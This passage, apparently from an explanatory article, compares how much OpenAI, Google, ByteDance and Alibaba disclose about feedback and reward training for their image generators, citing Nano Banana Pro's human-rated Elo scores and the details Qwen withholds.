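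Unlike the Chinese reports, these cards don't describe preference training. OpenAI doesn't explain who judges ordinary images for quality, which reward models it uses, or how their scores change the generator. The feedback it does describe is for training a classifier that blocks images, rather than improving the images the generator makes.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* covers Nano Banana Pro. It names the chips and software used for training, presents test results, and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general model on which Nano Banana Pro is based, for further information. In Google's tests with human raters, Nano Banana Pro had an Elo rating of 1,198 for rendered text, compared with 1,150 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Such a result can show that people prefer the new model, but not whether the improvement came from feedback training, better data or a larger network.

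ByteDance and Alibaba also withhold important details. The Qwen developers don't publish their reward weights, the score gap a prompt needed to stay in training, or the exact denoising steps they trained. Other researchers can follow the method but can't repeat the run or check how much of the 78-point gain came from each part.
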